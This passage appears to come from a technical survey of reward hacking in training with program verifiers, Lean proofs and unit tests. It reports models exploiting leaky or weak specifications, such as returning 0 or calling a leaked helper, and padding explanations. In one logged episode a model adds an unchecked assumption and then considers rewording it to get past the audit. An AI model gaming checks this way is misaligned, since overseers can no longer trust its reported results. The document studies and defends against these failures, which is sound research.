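The Cowbell program is a false accept, since it belongs to S but not to I, the set of outputs that meet the intended task. The grader correctly accepts the farm program, which returns the right area for every valid a and b, but the task fails as training. It was meant to reward the model for working out the formula and turning it into code, but the model could get the reward by calling a function it had been given. Comparing S with I doesn't reveal this problem, because both sets concern only the finished program, not what the model had to do to produce it.

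Leakage is hard to avoid in small tasks. The `SumN` method in the first section has the postcondition `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`, so a model could skip the loop and return that expression. For many arithmetic problems, a complete specification is the answer. Sorting is a better training task in this respect, because "in order, with the same elements" describes the result without showing how to compute it. Dafny lets an author mark a helper function as `ghost`, so that specifications can use it but running code cannot call it. Marking the helper in the farm task as `ghost` would have blocked the model's one-line solution, although the model could still have copied the formula from the helper's body.

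Neither program broke the cheating check's rules. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden construct. The program that returns 0 does neither, so it counts as a strict success. A system could solve every task the way the model solved Cowbell Packing and still have a hack rate of zero.

Five prompts out of 265 are enough to show that the model exploited weak and leaky specifications, but not how often. Tan describes the inspection as diagnostic rather than exhaustive, and it doesn't establish how much of the 0.581 came from real solutions. The staged reward may also have contributed, since Tan saw the model drift towards templates that build without verifying, which earn 0.1 each.

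### What remained after filtering

Tan then tried to remove the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the description, and on how much of the solution the specification leaked. The filter kept the 1,149 tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, with at most slight leakage.

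The filter kept only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%), compared with 294 of the 443 tasks (66%) from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. This fits the suspicion that the APPS specifications were poor, but it does not show how many were faulty, because the filter also discarded tasks for being easy and a language model assigned the scores it used.

On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's mean reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline.

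The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 is an unreliable estimate of how much of the original reward came from hacking, because the filtered tasks also came from eight sources instead of one and required the model to return its code in a structured JSON format. The untrained model's reward was already much lower on the new tasks (0.003 instead of 0.022), before it could have learned to exploit anything. Tan concludes only that reward is harder to obtain on the filtered tasks and more closely tied to skill at writing verified code.

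Filtering also leaves the training algorithm less to work with. Eight programs for the same prompt teach the model nothing if they all receive the same reward. If each one verifies independently with probability p, and partial credit is ignored, the group contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

This is about 0.99 for p = 0.5 but only 0.15 for p = 0.02. Tasks with easy solutions gave the model frequent early successes, and without those tasks most groups contained only failures.

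In a last experiment, Tan switched to a model with 30 billion parameters, allowed it up to four attempts per task, and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. After training, the model verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks within four attempts.

The thesis's abstract states that this training "improves the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%". However, the 9.7% is the 7B model's mean reward of 0.097 on a single attempt, which would have been the same if 97% of its programs had built and none had verified. The 31.1% is the 30B model's verified pass rate within four attempts. A fairer starting point is the 30B model's rate before training, which was 5.4% within four attempts. The improvement from 5.4% to 31.1% is still large.

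Few of those successes came from acting on the error messages. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 90 ended with a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. In more than half of the logged training episodes that began with a failure, the model's later attempts shrank to empty or nearly empty code.

### Guarding the specification against the model

A model that cannot satisfy a specification might change it instead. Ma and colleagues built their training environment to prevent this. It extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares the parsed content of every clause, rather than its raw text, with the original. A submission may reformat the specification or reorder independent clauses, but it fails if it weakens or drops a postcondition, strengthens a precondition, narrows a type, or deletes the measure that shows a loop or function will end.

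Another part of the audit checks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as unchecked assumptions, axioms, and directives that exclude code from verification. It rejects any that the model added but allows those from the task's author. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this part depends on how good its list of constructs is for the language, whereas the comparison of specifications needs no such list.

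The scoring discourages cheating. A program that verifies with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, and assuming what the model should have proved scores −2 or less.

A verifier breaks a specification into proof obligations, such as each postcondition and each array access that must stay in bounds. The environment gives partial credit for the weighted share of these that a submission proves, instead of Tan's flat 0.1. It counts the obligations before the model starts, so a model gains nothing by adding a trivial loop invariant such as `true` and proving it. In the `Find` task from the first section, a program that always returns the array's length satisfies two of the three postconditions and would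 earn about two thirds of a point, compared with 3 points for a complete proof.

Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's verification rate on held-out DafnyBench code-generation tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a plain pass-or-fail reward in the same environment. The model wrote both the program and the proof annotations for these tasks. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark derived from SWE-bench Verified, its rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures slightly overstate performance, because Ma and colleagues report results from the saved version of the model that scored best on the held-out tasks. They also report that attempts to tamper with the specification or the proof had almost disappeared by the end of training.

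None of this tests whether the specifications were good. The Cowbell program leaves its specification untouched, assumes nothing and verifies, so it would pass the audit and score the maximum of 3. DafnyBench may contain similar tasks. Tan's filter rejected a third of the DafnyBench tasks it examined, though perhaps some only for being easy. Ma and colleagues did not filter their tasks by whether the specification matched a described purpose, and could hardly have done so in the same way, because their model works from the specification alone.

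Guarding a specification can also preserve one that no program can satisfy. In one logged episode, the model identified that its task had such a specification and added an unchecked assumption to complete the proof. The verifier then reported every obligation as proved, but the audit replaced the reward with a penalty. On its next turn, the model considered whether rewording the assumption would get it past the audit. The penalty was justified, but no honest program could have passed this task, so S was empty.

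### A proof about a model of the patch

SWE-Proof shows another gap between a proof and the task. Each of its 500 tasks pairs a SWE-bench Verified issue with a specification for Nagini, a program verifier for Python. The specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. The model writes a separate Python program that captures the behaviour the fix should have, and Nagini verifies that program rather than the actual code of Django or SymPy.

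Ma and colleagues also ran a version of the benchmark that required the model to submit a patch to the real project along with the verified program. They graded the patch with SWE-bench's withheld tests. Before this training, the model produced a fully verified program for 76.1% of held-out issues but a passing patch for only 59.6%. So for at least 16.5% of the issues, its proof was valid but its patch failed.

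A patch can fail in this situation because it doesn't behave like the verified program, because the Nagini specification leaves out something the issue requires, or because the withheld tests check for details that the issue doesn't mention, as many tests in SWE-bench Verified do. The published rates don't separate these cases.

Training raised the best rates to 88.1% for verified programs and 72.5% for passing patches. That training run included a second model, trained only to write proof annotations, which could complete the first model's proofs. In a run without the second model, the verification rate rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the rate of passing patches showed no clear trend, so better proofs about the separate program did not reliably lead to better patches.

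### Misstated theorems in mathematics

Proof checkers for mathematics raise the same problem in a simpler form, because there is no running code to represent. Someone translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal statement, a model writes a proof, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in training. They note that an earlier survey treated verifiable rewards as nearly immune to gaming, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They respond that the kernel certifies the formal statement but does not establish that the statement encodes the intended problem.

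*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) analyses a faulty early version of a problem from CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word W made of the letters a and b, which repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ and n is at least 1. The task is to prove that at least n finite words are "ubiquitous", where a word U is ubiquitous if aU, bU, Ua and Ub all appear in W.

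The Lean version expressed "minimal period N" with two hypotheses:

```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The second line was supposed to rule out any shorter period. But N' can be 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. Since N is at least 3, the hypothesis requires that 0 not be a period, so no word satisfies it. Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, so a proof of a few lines settles the problem without mentioning ubiquitous words. Requiring 0 < N' < N repairs the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it. In Dafny, any program would similarly verify under a precondition that no input satisfies.

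A misstatement can also make a true claim unprovable. A problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The claim is that M is a proper subset of N. For b = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, b² − 4b + 5 equals 2, 1, 2, 5, 10, so N contains every number in M (2, 5, 10, 17 and so on) and also 1.

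The Lean statement used natural numbers, and Lean defines subtraction on them as 0 whenever the result would be negative. For b = 1, Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and then adds 5. The five values become 5, 5, 5, 5, 10. The number 2 is missing from N but still belongs to M, so the claim is false and no prover can succeed. The relationship has reversed, with N inside M. Dafny would not have caused this error, because it computes 1 − 4 as −3 even when both numbers have the type `nat`.

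A faithful translation of a problem can still be false because the original problem is wrong. One task in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, concerns the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. According to the task, the solutions satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. For n = 1 it gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides are 16.

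### How common the faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, a total of 10,318 problem entries. The checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these (the paper gives 399 in one place), the tool could prove the fault mechanically, for instance by finding numbers for which the theorem is false or by showing that its hypotheses contradict each other.

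Neither number is an error rate, because the 13 versions include several copies of the same benchmark and one statement can produce more than one finding. Most findings are warnings about risky expressions, such as 1,518 possible divisions by zero, whose result Lean defines as 0. In a sample of 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers checked by hand, 42 pointed to real faults. The automatic checks also miss any statement that is sound in itself but expresses a different problem from the intended one. One Lean version of a 1983 Olympiad problem states the inequality to be proved but omits the second half of the question, which is to determine when equality occurs.

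Half of the proven faults (199) are of one kind and come from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files contain axioms (claims that Lean accepts without proof). In one of the researchers' examples, the axiom states that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1. That is true, but a prover asked to show it could just cite the axiom because, as in the farm task, the file that sets the problem also contains the answer.

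The checking software can also have bugs. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let Lean report success on some proofs that used the command `apply?`, although the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug. The fault was in how the grader applied the specification, not in a misstated theorem, and Lean's developers fixed it without changing any problem statement.

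To see how misstatements affect scores, the researchers took 20 problems with proven faults that made them unprovable and corrected them by hand. The two models had solved none of the original versions. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The sample is tiny, but the result confirms that impossible problems can hide some of a model's ability. Weak statements inflate scores. The provers' pass rates on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, were lower on a version in which people had strengthened the weak statements. A single benchmark can contain both faults, so a plausible overall score does not show that its statements are right.

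Statements of open research problems can be wrong in the same way. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and mathematicians have been translating them into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal statement of Problem 124 on its own. That statement was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

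The risk grows when a program writes a new formal statement for each answer it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a grading pipeline that translates each answer into a formal claim and then tries to prove it. Its precision is 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepts are wrong.

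## What training does with errors in a specification

On a benchmark, a wrong output that the grader accepts raises a model's score only as often as the model produces it. Training also makes that output more common, because the algorithm raises the probability of every output the grader rewards.

Suppose that for some hard task, 0.1% of a model's outputs are correct, 1% are false accepts, and the grader rejects the other 98.9%. False accepts are easier to reach than correct solutions, perhaps because a single line that returns 0 passes, as in Tan's Dafny run. Suppose also that training penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as in OpenAI's sign-flip case. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training is optimal when the original weight of every accepted output, correct or not, is multiplied by the same factor, e^{1/β}, where β is the strength of the penalty.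 A weaker penalty means a larger factor.

| Factor | Rejected | False accepts | Correct | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 4.8% | 52.7% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 83.4% | 8.3% | 91.8% |

Correct outputs become more common too, so the run can look like progress. But the ratio stays at ten false accepts for each correct output, because the grader rewards both equally. If 20% of the original outputs had been correct, with the same 1% of false accepts, then one in 21 accepted outputs would have been a false accept throughout training. False accepts that are rare before training can therefore dominate after it if correct outputs start out even rarer.

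Without the penalty, training can favour the more common of the two even further. Suppose the model has an adjustable number for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax function. The derivative of the average reward r̄ with respect to output i's number is then pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the output's probability and rᵢ is its reward. Training therefore initially raises the false accept's number ten times as fast as the correct solution's.

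### When a higher measured score can mean worse work

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when optimising an imperfect reward could lower the true one. A policy π, in their terms, gives each possible action a probability in every situation, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

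$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that if every randomised policy is available, a change of policy can raise the measured reward while lowering the intended one, unless the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Considering only policies whose measured score is close to the best possible does not prevent the problem, since the theorem covers any set that includes every policy sufficiently close to some given policy.

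A pass-or-fail grader for a single task shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose a model gives a correct, accepted answer half the time and a wrong, rejected answer otherwise. If it switches to giving only wrong answers, 60% of which are false accepts, its pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while its rate of correct answers falls from 50% to 0. False rejects can cause the same problem. If a model always gives a correct answer that the grader rejects, it can raise its pass rate from 0 to 50% by switching to an accepted correct answer half the time and rejected nonsense the other half, though its rate of correct answers falls from 100% to 50%.

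For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies behave differently, every reward function can be paired with a non-constant one that ranks the policies differently but is still unhackable. For instance, if a model must always give the same answer to one task, a grader whose only errors are false accepts is unhackable, because every answer it rejects is wrong. This no longer holds with several tasks, because the model can score higher by giving up one correct solution for two false accepts.

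The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. Experiments are needed to measure how often training does harm.

### Training with a known true score

Arunkumar and colleagues built a setting where they could measure the true reward of every output, which most experiments cannot do. Their tasks use authorization policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the login level. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, and a computer can check them all.

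The model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Precision P is the share of the named features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Recall R is the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation names, calculated for the set that gives the highest share. The true score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

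Suppose a policy's only blocking rule stops guests from deleting files. An explanation of a blocked deletion that names the role and the tool scores 1. An explanation that names all ten features has full recall but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 1/3. A grader that checks only whether the named features are sufficient gives both explanations full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared the exact grader with seven kinds of degraded grader. Before training, they measured each grader's selection error. For two explanations with different true scores, this is the probability that the grader scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each grader and scored it on 96 cases from policies it had not trained on. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

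| Grader | What it does | Selection error | True score after training (one value per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Computes the true score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the named features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature with probability 0.15 | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
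| Coarse | Treats three related features as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Has a language model read off the named features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The stale policy's selection error depends on which rule is missing, and the judge's 0.090 comes from a separate audit on the training policies.

Under the sufficiency grader, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the model learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when only three determined the decision. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The model learned almost nothing from the outcome-only grader. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight attempts in a group usually earned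 the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal.

The stale policy is also a systematic error, but it did no harm. The training algorithm mostly compares the scores of two explanations, and although the stale policy shifted scores, it didn't often change which one was higher.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in other software, with two models and eight configurations. They define damage as the true score after exact training minus the true score after training with the degraded grader. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The damage was 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones, and differences in the size of the trained component, numerical precision and length of training did not explain the gap. Only about 0.08 of the original 0.218 was a fall from the starting score,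 and the rest was improvement that the model missed.

The setting is narrow, with one family of tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters. The "true" score is also a specification, and it did not reveal the padding on five real policies held out from training. The model that had learned to pad scored highest on them, at 0.779 against 0.740 and 0.745 for the exactly trained models, though the differences were within the margin of error.

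### Leaky tests that inflated the reward

Unit tests are a less artificial case. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. In each of five pairs of runs, one run used the original tests as the grader, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 generated tests per problem. The runs were otherwise the same, and each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the design and criteria before seeing the results.

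Reward during training was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the larger, generated suite. In the runs that used the original tests, about 50.0% of outputs passed both sets of tests, and another 8.8% passed only the original ones. In the runs that used the generated tests, 50.4% of outputs passed them. Nearly all the extra reward therefore came from outputs that failed the generated tests.

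On 292 held-out problems, however, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. The 95% upper bound on the loss from the weaker tests was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because training improved the models by only about two points in total, and a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

False accepts also stayed at about 15% of rewarded outputs throughout training, which is consistent with the invented example, where training multiplies correct outputs and false accepts by the same factor. There was also no single trick to learn, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different on the problem that supplied the most persistent false accepts, and untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes. The share of false accepts didn't grow in 800-step runs on two other small models either, though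 for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four points.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Some researchers argue that training tolerates an unreliable grader. Suppose a grader accepts wrong outputs at random with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b. A wrong output then earns a on average and a correct one 1 − b, so correct outputs keep an advantage of

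$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b.$$

If errors in the specification make the grader reject 15% of correct outputs and accept 15% of incorrect ones, J (the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for incorrect ones) is 0.70. Training still favours correct outputs, though more slowly than it would without the errors. If both error rates are 50%, J is zero and the reward carries no information about correctness.

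Gupta and Joshi review the evidence on how reward errors affect training. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed the rewards for up to 15% of groups of attempts, results stayed within 2 points of the noise-free result, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

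A grader might always accept one recognisable kind of wrong output, which initially makes up 15% of wrong outputs, and always reject the rest. Its initial false-accept rate is the same as that of a grader that accepts each wrong output with probability 0.15. The random grader gives every kind of wrong output the same expected reward, but under the systematic grader a model can get full reward by producing more of the accepted kind, which raises the false-accept rate.

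In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested training with a faulty grader on sums of decimal numbers, whose correct answers a program can compute. They made the grader accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly added it to their normal reasoning, and their accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct grader. When the word was "python", they wrote code, invented its output and stopped doing the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

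The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another experiment, the grader accepted answers close to the right one. Accepting only those on one side did more harm than accepting those on both, although the one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Phrases that were rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers usually faded. An error becomes dangerous when the model can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it and doing so displaces correct work.

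This resolves much of the disagreement, but random errors can still do harm. In the authorization experiment, 15% noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency grader. The noise applied to each of ten features separately, so it corrupted about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

### What a proof changes

A grader proven to match its specification reproduces the specification's errors every time. Suppose an earlier version had bugs that reversed 5% of its verdicts at random. Any output the specification accepts, whether correct or wrong, received an average reward of 0.95, and any output it rejects received 0.05. Without the bugs, these rewards become 1 and 0. Training then moves faster towards both correct solutions and wrongly accepted ones, but the wrong ones gain no advantage over the correct ones.

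Verifying the grader can make matters worse if it removes a fault that happened to block the false accept, as the crash on an empty list did in the sorting grader. Even a fault that blocks the false accept only some of the time may keep models from exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi report that models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

A model can learn to exploit an error only if the same error applies across a kind of output that the model can recognise and produce again. Repeatability alone is not enough. When Arunkumar and colleagues seeded their noise to make the rewards reproducible, the models did not learn to pad in response.

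A repeatable error is easier to confirm than a random one. One run shows that a verified grader accepts a particular wrong output. A grader with a 5% random error rate would pass the same wrong output three times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 8,000, so the proof saves few reruns. It saves more work in locating the fault, because the engineer knows to look in the specification or the proof's assumptions.

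Someone still has to find a wrong output that the grader accepts. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This measure ranked the problems well, with a correlation of 0.80 with the later share of false accepts. But if 1% of a problem's outputs are false accepts, the chance that 16 samples include none is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Programs written during training later exposed false accepts on 74 problems where the initial sampling had found none.

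Someone also has to recognise the output as wrong. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger suite had rejected, only 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger suite, such as invalid inputs or tests that rejected correct code.

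## How a specification can be checked against the intended task

No proof can show that a formula matches what a person wants, because that want is not itself a formula. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the user is the only oracle for a specification, meaning the only source of right answers to check it against. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurred more than once. Both readings can be specified precisely, but comparing the two formulas cannot show which one the user meant.

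A user who can't read Dafny can often still say what the output should be for a small input. Several methods use such answers, or substitutes for them, to find faults in a specification.

### Soundness and completeness on examples

Suppose we have some input-output pairs that we know are correct, and some wrong pairs made by altering the outputs. A specification is sound on these examples if it accepts every correct pair, and complete if it rejects every wrong one. Its completeness score is the share of wrong pairs it rejects. Neither check needs a program, so an author can run both before anyone has attempted the task. In the earlier notation, a specification that is sound for every possible output has no false rejects (I ⊆ S), and one that is complete for every possible output has no false accepts (S ⊆ I).

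Take a method that returns the largest element `m` of a non-empty list `a`, with this postcondition:

```
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> m >= a[k]
```

For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct output is 5. The postcondition accepts it, so it is sound on this example. Now alter the output to 3, 14 and 100. The postcondition rejects 3, which is smaller than 4 and 5, but accepts 14 and 100, so its completeness score is 1/3. The author has forgotten to say that the result must occur in the list:

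```
ensures m in a
```

With both lines, the specification still accepts 5 and rejects all three wrong outputs. In this case it is also sound and complete for every non-empty list. The four pairs could not establish this, but it follows from the fact that a non-empty list of integers has exactly one largest value.

The score depends heavily on how someone alters the outputs. If the wrong outputs had been 1, 3 and 4, the first version would have rejected all three and scored 1.0. Lahiri's earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), altered integers by adding or subtracting a random number from 1 to 10. About half of the outputs altered this way would be too large, so the first version would score about 0.5. The paper used three examples per task and up to five altered outputs for each. With a few exceptions, specifications that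 people labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it.

Checking soundness likewise depends on which examples someone tries. Suppose the author had required `m` to be greater than the element at every other position. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the output 5 satisfies this requirement, but for [2, 7, 7] no output does. Only an example in which the largest value appears more than once would expose the fault.

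An altered output may also be correct. In the divisor task, 5 is as good an answer as 3 when n is 15, and a good specification should accept both. Lahiri therefore reports the fraction of altered outputs that a specification rejects, rather than requiring it to reject them all. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a search for any output that the postcondition accepts other than the expected one. The search tries random values first, then small changes to the expected output. It suits tasks with one right answer, but it would wrongly flag a good specification for the divisor task.

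Despite these weaknesses, example-based checks find faults that experts miss. In one of Lahiri's cases, a specification for the common elements of two lists required the result to contain only elements that occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but the empty list satisfies both conditions for any two lists, because nothing requires the common elements to appear in the result. The automated check found the gap, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" closed it. Across the evaluation, the checks exposed three mislabelled specifications and two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste errors.

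A fixed set of examples still overstates a specification's completeness. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) compared completeness scores from known bug-triggering inputs with scores from a verifier that searches for such inputs itself, and found that the known inputs gave higher scores.

### Training models to write stronger specifications

Two projects have turned these ideas into rewards for models that write specifications for finished, unannotated Dafny programs. A program verifier alone is a poor grader for this task, because the postcondition `true` verifies for every program that terminates without errors. When *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only valid syntax and successful verification, more specifications verified as training went on, but their quality declined because the model left out clauses that were hard to prove.

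They therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny has to prove two implications:

$$\text{pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow\text{pre}_{\text{new}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow(\text{post}_{\text{new}}\Rightarrow\text{post}_{\text{ref}}).$$

The left one guarantees that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The right one guarantees that the new specification accepts no output the reference rejects on those inputs. If the reference for the largest element had only the first `ensures` line, a model that added `m in a` would earn the reward. If the reference had both lines and the model wrote only the first, the proof would fail, because 14 satisfies the first line but does not occur in the list.

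On 300 programs of an unfamiliar kind, the largest model's specifications verified 14.0% of the time, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, the pipeline kept those that Dafny could verify, and people only spot-checked the results. A reference could therefore be as weak as the specifications the reward was supposed to discourage.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reference specification that is too weak. The method `findItem` searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. The reference requires only that a match exists if `found` is true, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added the condition that `found` must be true if the first item matches. This made its specification stronger than the reference and earned the full reward,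 although the specification still allows `found` to be false when the match comes later. Because the reward is all or nothing, the model could not earn more by improving the specification further.

SpecRL scores a specification by how many wrong outputs it rejects:

1. A language model proposes inputs, and SpecRL runs the program on them to obtain the outputs.
2. The language model proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, such as the sum of the list for the largest-element task.
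3. SpecRL turns the candidate specification into an executable condition, "if the precondition holds, then the postcondition holds", and evaluates it on each wrong pair. The candidate rejects a pair if the condition is false.

While building the tests, SpecRL also has a language model look for weaknesses that the tests miss, and adds more tests. It made 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs for about $250.

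The reward is 0.05 if the output contains readable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. A candidate that verifies also earns

$$0.50\times\frac{\text{wrong pairs rejected}}{\text{all wrong pairs}}.$$

On `findItem`, the reference rejects 2 of the 8 wrong pairs and would score 0.625, while the Re:Form-style specification rejects 5 and would score 0.8125. The model trained with SpecRL produced a specification that requires `found` to be true if and only if some item matches, which rejects all 8 and scores 1. Obviously empty specifications, such as a postcondition of `true`, score 0.

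Huang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 programs it had not trained on, with eight attempts each. The number of programs with a verified specification rose from 26 (11.21%) to 39 (16.81%), and completeness rose from 21.35% to 27.00%. The improvements of 49.96% and 26.46% reported in the abstract are relative gains.

Training with the Re:Form-style reward produced 33 verified specifications and lowered completeness. Comparing completeness favours SpecRL, since SpecRL trained its model on the same kind of test. Re:Form's own measure, which is how often a specification is provably at least as strong as the reference, gives a fairer comparison. SpecRL's model met this standard for 21 programs, slightly more than the Re:Form-style model's 18.

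Completeness also means little without soundness. A postcondition of `false`, for example, rejects every wrong output but also every correct one. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification reward for a smaller model, its completeness rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but fewer of its specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. Even the 27.00% average must include specifications that failed verification, because it could not exceed 16.81% if only verified ones counted.

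Both projects measure how well a specification describes a given program rather than the intended task. Suppose the program for finding the largest element has a bug that makes it stop one position early. On [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 4, so SpecRL would record 4 as the correct output and could include 5 among the wrong ones.

A specification can be too strict for grading even if the program it is checked against is correct. Suppose the task is to return any divisor greater than 1, and the program returns the smallest one, which is 3 for 15. SpecRL could then reward a specification for rejecting 5, and Re:Form would accept "the smallest divisor" as stronger than "some divisor". If that specification were used for grading, it would fail a correct program that returns 5. To use SpecRL's tests on a grading specification, someone would have to confirm that the recorded outputs are right and the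 altered ones are wrong.

### Asking the user about disputed cases

A user can't inspect thousands of examples, so a tool has to choose which ones to show. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which has a language model write several candidate programs and tests. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.

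For example, suppose a user requests the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder shows the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. The user resolves this ambiguity in the request without reading any code or logic, and any tests they approve can be used in later checks.

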